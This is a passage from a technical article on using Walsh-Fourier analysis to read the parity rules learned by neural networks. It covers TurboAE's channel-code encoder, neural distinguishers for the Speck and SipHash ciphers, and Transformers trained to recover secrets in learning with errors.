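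The influences alone nearly determine these rules. The first block's influences are 15/16, 13/16, 13/16, 13/16 and 15/16, and the paper proves that any five-bit function with these influences equals the learned one after negating some inputs, the output, or both. The researchers call this a very special case, since in general many functions share the same influences.

They also searched for the best parity with an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. They treated the encoder as a black box and looked for the mask that, moved along the message, disagreed with the fewest outputs. With a range of ten positions, the best-fitting masks found for the three blocks gave outputs that differed from the network's on about 10%, 2% and 25% of bits, including differences at the ends of the string. With only five positions, the best masks found disagreed on 47%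 to 49% of bits in the largest test. The five positions apparently started too far ahead and left out bits j − 1 and j − 2, and a mask with bits missing does no better than chance.

A quick test can show whether an output is a parity before any search begins. The test draws two random inputs x and y and checks whether f(x) f(y) = f(xy), where xy is the bit-by-bit product of the signs. A parity always passes. By orthogonality, the average of f(x) f(y) f(xy) is the sum of the cubed Walsh coefficients, so a function passes with probability (1 + Σ f̂(S)³)/2. The second block always passes. The first and third, once negated, pass about 77% and 62.5% of the time, while a random function passes about half the time. Devroye and colleagues extend the test to codes by comparing outputs at different positions, but the test does not return the mask.

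To test the recovered rules in use, the researchers paired the exact formulas with BCJR, a standard decoding algorithm, in place of TurboAE's decoder network. On Gaussian noise, this made fewer errors than the original network at every noise level tested. Replacing the first and third blocks with their best parities worked just as well, and slightly better at some noise levels. The researchers suggest that the nonlinear exceptions may be a "bug" that remained because training never quite reached a parity. On noise with more extreme values, TurboAE's decoder did comparatively well.

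Devroye and colleagues also tried the Goldreich-Levin search on this encoder in 2023. The search found the masks in the table, and the signs of its estimates resolve a small discrepancy between the 2022 and 2023 formulas for the third block. The 2022 formula contains an extra 1, which would negate the output and reverse all four signs. The 2023 formula omits the 1 and fits the measurements.

### How the parities arose in training

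The 2023 study also trained the binary encoder several times from scratch. It shows examples from four independent runs of the first block, and in each example at most 5 of the 32 coefficients held 95% of the energy.

The encoder in the table doesn't meet that description. By its exact formula, the first block has one coefficient of size 26/32, seven of 6/32 and 24 of 2/32. The five largest hold 80% of the energy, and it takes 20 to reach 95%. A function that differs from a parity at only one of the 32 settings also needs 20 coefficients to reach 95%, although its coefficient on the mask is 0.94. The number of coefficients needed is a poor measure of how close a function is to a parity, because it is small for an exact parity and for a function like the third block, which has no single mask, but large for a parity with a few exceptions.

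During training, higher-degree masks replaced the single-bit masks that dominate an untrained encoder. Devroye and colleagues say this may be related to Abbe and colleagues' staircase functions, though they note that the setups differ. TurboAE's training had no target function with smaller parities built in, so a similar order of learning doesn't show that the mechanism is the same.

Repeated runs gave different spectra. With the same initial weights, the second block's largest coefficient was on the same mask in all four runs shown, and the researchers call the dominant coefficients "somewhat stable". A mask read from one trained encoder may not apply to another, because another run may produce a different code that works about as well.

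There is some evidence for why encoders learn parities even though training doesn't require them. The researchers replaced the encoder network with a table of Walsh coefficients, fixed the decoder to BCJR, and calculated the loss along straight lines between pairs of codes, each made of three different parities. Both ends of every line they tried were local minima, but a code made of three copies of x₁x₂ ⊕ x₃x₄ (with products of 0/1 bits), whose energy is spread equally over 16 masks, was not. This supports the idea that the task itself favours parities, but a minimum along a line may not be a minimum in other directions, and the real encoder may not be able to represent every such table.

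The 2022 paper also compares the spectra of an encoder trained with real-valued outputs, the same encoder after taking the signs of its outputs, and the encoder after retraining with signs. The largest coefficients were similar at all three stages, so taking the sign created few new peaks in these networks, unlike in the constructed examples in earlier sections.

### What a neural distinguisher sees

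Speck32/64 is a small block cipher that encrypts 32 bits at a time under a 64-bit key. Each round uses only modular addition, bit rotation and XOR, so cryptographers call it an ARX cipher. The full version has 22 rounds, and attacks on fewer rounds show how much security margin is left. To train a neural distinguisher, the attacker

1. fixes a plaintext difference Δ,
2. encrypts random plaintexts P and P ⊕ Δ under a random key for a few rounds, and labels the resulting pair of ciphertexts "real",
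3. creates an equal number of pairs of random strings, labelled "random",
4. trains a network to give the probability that a pair is real.

The network's input is either both ciphertexts C and C′ (64 bits) or only their difference C ⊕ C′ (32 bits). It does not include the plaintexts or the key. The first such network, from 2019, classified 92.9% of examples correctly after five rounds. A classical distinguisher that used the probabilities of ciphertext differences got 91.1%, so the network also used information in the ciphertexts' values beyond their difference.

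A differential-linear mask selects bits of the ciphertext difference whose XOR is biased when the plaintext difference is Δ. Hadipour, Derbez and Eichlseder (2024) define the correlation of a linear mask as c = 2P − 1, where P is the probability that the XOR of the selected bits is 0. This definition also applies here. Random strings have a correlation of zero. The number of examples needed to detect a correlation of c is proportional to 1/c², as with the Walsh coefficients in earlier sections.

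On the 64-bit input, a mask that selects the same positions in C and C′ is a classical differential-linear mask, because its parity depends only on the difference between the two ciphertexts. The parity of any other mask depends on the ciphertexts' values.

### From correlations to Walsh coefficients

The Walsh coefficients of a good distinguisher come close to listing the cipher's correlations. Suppose the network sees only the difference, written as a string of signs d. Let r(d) be the probability of d in real data divided by its probability in random data. Since random differences are uniform, the Walsh coefficient of r on a mask S is the average of χ_S(d) over real data, which is the correlation c_S. Therefore

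r(d) = 1 + Σ c_S χ_S(d), summed over all nonempty masks S.

With equal numbers of real and random examples, the ideal probability that an example is real is r/(r + 1). Rescaled to run from −1 to +1, this becomes (r − 1)/(r + 1), which is about (r − 1)/2 when r is close to 1. The coefficient on each mask is then about c_S/2.

Uniform queries also suit this task. Half of the training data is uniformly random strings, so the analyst doesn't have to worry that the network's outputs on such strings are meaningless.

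If only one mask has a nonzero correlation c, the numbers are easy to calculate exactly:

| Correlation c | Best accuracy | Coefficient of the rescaled probability | Coefficient of the sign output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 0.27 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 0.005 | 1 |

The accuracy is 50% plus a quarter of the correlation, because the XOR also takes the value expected of real data in half of the random examples. The formula 2a − 1 from the first section does not apply, since the label is no longer a parity. A distinguisher may compute its mask's parity perfectly and still be right only 52.5% of the time.

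When two masks are biased, the decision may depend only on the stronger one. Suppose two independent parities have correlations of 0.3 and 0.1. The ideal decision follows the first parity on every input, because the second is too weak to change it. The sign output therefore has a coefficient of 1 on the first mask and 0 on the second, while the rescaled probability has coefficients of about 0.15 and 0.05. An analyst who wants to find every biased mask should measure the probability.

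### Masks that search tools missed

Cryptanalysts normally find differential-linear masks by analysing the cipher's design. For example, *Enhancing the MILP/MIQCP-based Automatic Search for Differential-Linear Distinguishers of Simon-Like Ciphers* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) turns the search into an optimisation problem with linear and quadratic constraints and gives it to a solver. Analytical estimates of a correlation are usually approximate. A common approximation for linear masks, which Hadipour and colleagues set out, follows one sequence of masks through the cipher and multiplies the correlations of the individual steps.

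In *Fourier Analysis of Neural Distinguishers*, Yuan and colleagues (2026) apply the Goldreich-Levin algorithm to trained distinguishers. They report finding better masks than existing search tools do. This is plausible, because a network learns from actual encryptions instead of multiplying approximate correlations round by round.

An analyst can check such a mask without trusting the network by encrypting fresh pairs, computing the XOR of the selected bits and counting how often it is zero. For a correlation of 0.01, about 160,000 pairs put the estimated correlation four standard errors from zero. A mask that passes works as a classical distinguisher without the network.

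*Approximating neural distinguishers using differential-linear imbalance* (2024) builds a distinguisher from many differential-linear masks and compares it with a neural network to see how much of the network's behaviour the masks explain, which testing a single mask doesn't show. It feeds the XORs selected by the masks into logistic regression, which bases its prediction on a weighted sum of them. For Speck32, the resulting distinguishers performed comparably to neural ones with less computation. A weighted sum of parities can therefore imitate much of what the networks do, although matching their accuracy doesn't prove that the networks compute that sum internally.

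Some rules may need parities combined in other ways. In *Rethinking Learning-based Symmetric Cryptanalysis*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a broad class of traditional distinguishers in Conjunctive Parity Form. As the name suggests, such a rule joins parities by AND. The AND of two parities, like the AND of two bits, has four Walsh coefficients of equal size, so the rule would show up as a group of equal peaks rather than a single one. They prove that rules in this class can be learned in sub-exponential time, though this is far from a guarantee of quick training. Guided by this analysis, they preprocessed the data and extended neural distinguishers for Speck32/64 from eight rounds to nine.

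### Carries and borrows

A mask is more convincing if the cipher's design explains its bias. In an ARX cipher, modular addition is the likely source, because rotation and XOR only move and combine parities.

Suppose we add two random numbers a and b, then repeat the addition with the lowest bit of a flipped. The lowest bit of the sum always changes. The next bit changes only if the carry changes, which happens half the time, and the bit after that changes a quarter of the time. The difference in the third bit therefore has a correlation of 0.5. So does the XOR of the differences in the second and third bits, because they disagree only when the change in the carry stops between them, which also happens a quarter of the time. A two-bit mask like this reflects how far carries usually travel.

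The difference in the second bit alone has a correlation of zero, but it always equals the lowest bit of b, because the carry changes exactly when that bit is 1. The XOR of the two therefore has a correlation of 1. A network needs b as well as the differences to use this relation. In Speck, anyone can compute one of the two numbers in the last addition from the ciphertext without the key, so a network given both ciphertexts has this extra information.

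Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Local Constraints Behind Fourier Analysis of Neural Distinguishers for SPECK32/64*, apply this kind of explanation to trained networks. They take the dominant parities of a distinguisher that reads both ciphertexts and rewrite them in terms of the variables of the last modular addition. Some are traditional parities that depend only on differences, while others also depend on the values. They explain the biases of both kinds by specific constraints on the addition.

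Hwang and colleagues then train a network for a boomerang attack, in which the attacker encrypts a pair of plaintexts, changes both ciphertexts and decrypts the results, looking for a known difference between the decrypted plaintexts. The network sees only the original ciphertext pair, and they match positive and negative examples so that the ciphertext difference does not separate them. The network's dominant parities now all have to use the ciphertext values themselves. Hwang and colleagues trace these parities to borrows in the subtractions of the first decryption step. Two subtractions that borrow in the same places leave a detectable pattern.

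Deriving a parity's bias from the addition is a stronger check than measuring it on fresh data, because only the derivation can predict which other parities should be biased and by how much. The derivation also helps to group masks, since several peaks in the spectrum may come from one carry condition, just as four peaks in TurboAE's third block come from one AND.

### A useful mask that the decision passes over

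In *On the Mismatch between Neural-Discovered Differential-Linear Features and Long-Round Distinguisher Construction*, Peyrin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask whether masks from networks trained on few rounds help to attack more rounds. They simplify the usual network by removing its deep residual layers and rearranging the first convolution along the bits of the ciphertext difference. On Speck32/64, the same mask remained dominant after these changes, so it did not depend on the removed layers.

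They first tested the readings on SipHash, another ARX design. To check the results, they evaluated every output mask with few selected bits and ranked them by correlation. The masks extracted from the trained distinguishers were concentrated near the top of the ranking and included several of the strongest. This is the most direct evidence among the cipher studies that a Walsh reading finds good masks when nobody has planted one. The ranking covers only masks with few bits, though, so a stronger mask with many bits could have gone unnoticed.

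The harder test used Speck128/128, the version with a 128-bit block. A known distinguisher for 18 rounds splits the cipher into 5 + 8 + 5 rounds. In the first five, a chosen plaintext difference turns into a fixed middle difference with some probability p. Over the next eight, a mask on the difference has a correlation r. Over the last five, a linear approximation with correlation q connects that mask to bits of the final ciphertexts. The overall correlation is roughly

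p × r × q²,

with q squared because the linear approximation has to hold for both ciphertexts.

The researchers repeatedly found masks with much larger r than the classical choice by using an eight-round distinguisher with the same middle difference. But when they extended these masks through the last five rounds, the overall correlations were considerably weaker. If one mask's r is four times as large as another's but its q is one-eighth as large, its overall correlation is one-sixteenth as large and the attack needs about 256 times as many pairs. The network was trained on eight rounds, so nothing in its training data depended on q.

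Peyrin and colleagues then added a sparsity constraint to the first convolutional layer to encourage masks with few bits. In 9 of 30 independent runs, the candidates read from that layer included the middle mask of the classical distinguisher, but the network's final decision favoured masks with a stronger eight-round correlation.

The two readings differed here because the first layer shows which combinations of bits are available to the rest of the network, while the output shows which of them the decision uses. The decision depends most on whatever best separates real from random after eight rounds. In the calculation with correlations of 0.3 and 0.1, the weaker mask had a coefficient of zero in the sign output, although it was biased and the ideal probability depended on it. Something similar could happen with the classical mask, and a function reading that omits it may be correct about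 the network but of little help to the cryptanalyst.

This gives limited support for reading the weights. Earlier sections took candidate masks from the weights and used a Walsh coefficient to accept or reject each one. For a long attack, that test would be wrong because it would tend to keep the masks that the last five rounds weaken most. It would be better to estimate r and q for each first-layer candidate and keep those with the largest r × q².

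The 30% success rate (nine out of 30) is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 48%. If runs are independent and the true rate is 30%, nine new runs would have a 96% chance of including the useful mask at least once, but they would also add many other candidates. A 128-bit difference has about 350,000 masks of at most three bits, so a short list would rarely contain a given one by luck, but a very long list would be little better than searching all small masks directly. The sparsity constraint favours small masks, so part of the success may come from the constraint and not from what the network learned about the cipher.

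Peyrin and colleagues also say that, to their knowledge, neural methods have not yet clearly beaten the strongest comparable classical attacks in the number of rounds attacked. For now, a mask from a distinguisher is best treated as a candidate for a classical search that takes the remaining rounds into account.

### Secrets in learning with errors

Learning with errors (LWE) is a problem behind many encryption schemes designed to withstand quantum computers. Each example consists of n random numbers a₁, …, aₙ between 0 and q − 1 and a label

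b = a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ + e (modulo q),

where s is a fixed secret and e is a small random error. If every sᵢ is 0 or 1, the secret is a mask that selects which numbers to add. For q = 2, the sum becomes an XOR and the problem becomes learning parity with noise, which the previous section covered.

For large q, errors vary in size, unlike in XOR. A sum modulo 1,000 can be wrong by 3 or by 400. The noise moves every label slightly instead of reversing some of them. Exact accuracy is therefore a very strict test. A network whose answers are usually within 20 of the true sum may be exactly right only a few percent of the time, while random guessing gives 0.1%. The Fourier expansion also changes, with products of complex roots of unity replacing the ±1-valued parities. Each input now has a frequency from 0 to q − 1, instead of being either included or left out.

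Approximate answers can be enough to recover the secret, just as weak accuracy on a parity can be enough to find its mask. If we add 500 to a₇, the true sum modulo 1,000 changes by 500 when the secret contains position 7 and stays the same otherwise. This test, the counterpart of the flipping vote, still works when the answers are off by 20.

In *How do Small Transformer Models Learn Hard Math Tasks?*, Saxena and Lauter studied encoder-only Transformers trained on LWE examples with sparse binary secrets. The secret could be recovered from the models even though their exact accuracy was near zero. The analysis points to a route outside the usual path from input to prediction. Saxena and Lauter located the secret in the positional embedding using dimensionality reduction, interventions on the model's internals, and linear probes (simple classifiers trained on those internals).

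A standard Transformer has no first-layer column for each input, but it does have a learned vector for each input position, called a positional embedding, which it combines with its representation of the number at that position. These vectors are therefore the natural place to look for a counterpart to the column norm.

In the original models, the secret was only implicit in these vectors, and extracting it took a lot of computation. Saxena and Lauter therefore added a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the positional embeddings, which pushes unneeded values towards zero. The secret could then be read directly from the parameters. As in the Speck experiment, a sparsity penalty made the weights easier to read, but it has to be applied during training, so it can't help with a model that someone else has already trained.

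LWE has a better final check than the code or the cipher, because one can test a proposed secret without the network. Modulo q, b minus the selected sum is always a small error for the right secret, but is spread evenly over all q values for a wrong one. With q = 1,000 and errors of at most 10, a wrong secret has a 2.1% chance of passing on one example and less than a one in 10¹⁶ chance of passing on ten independent examples.
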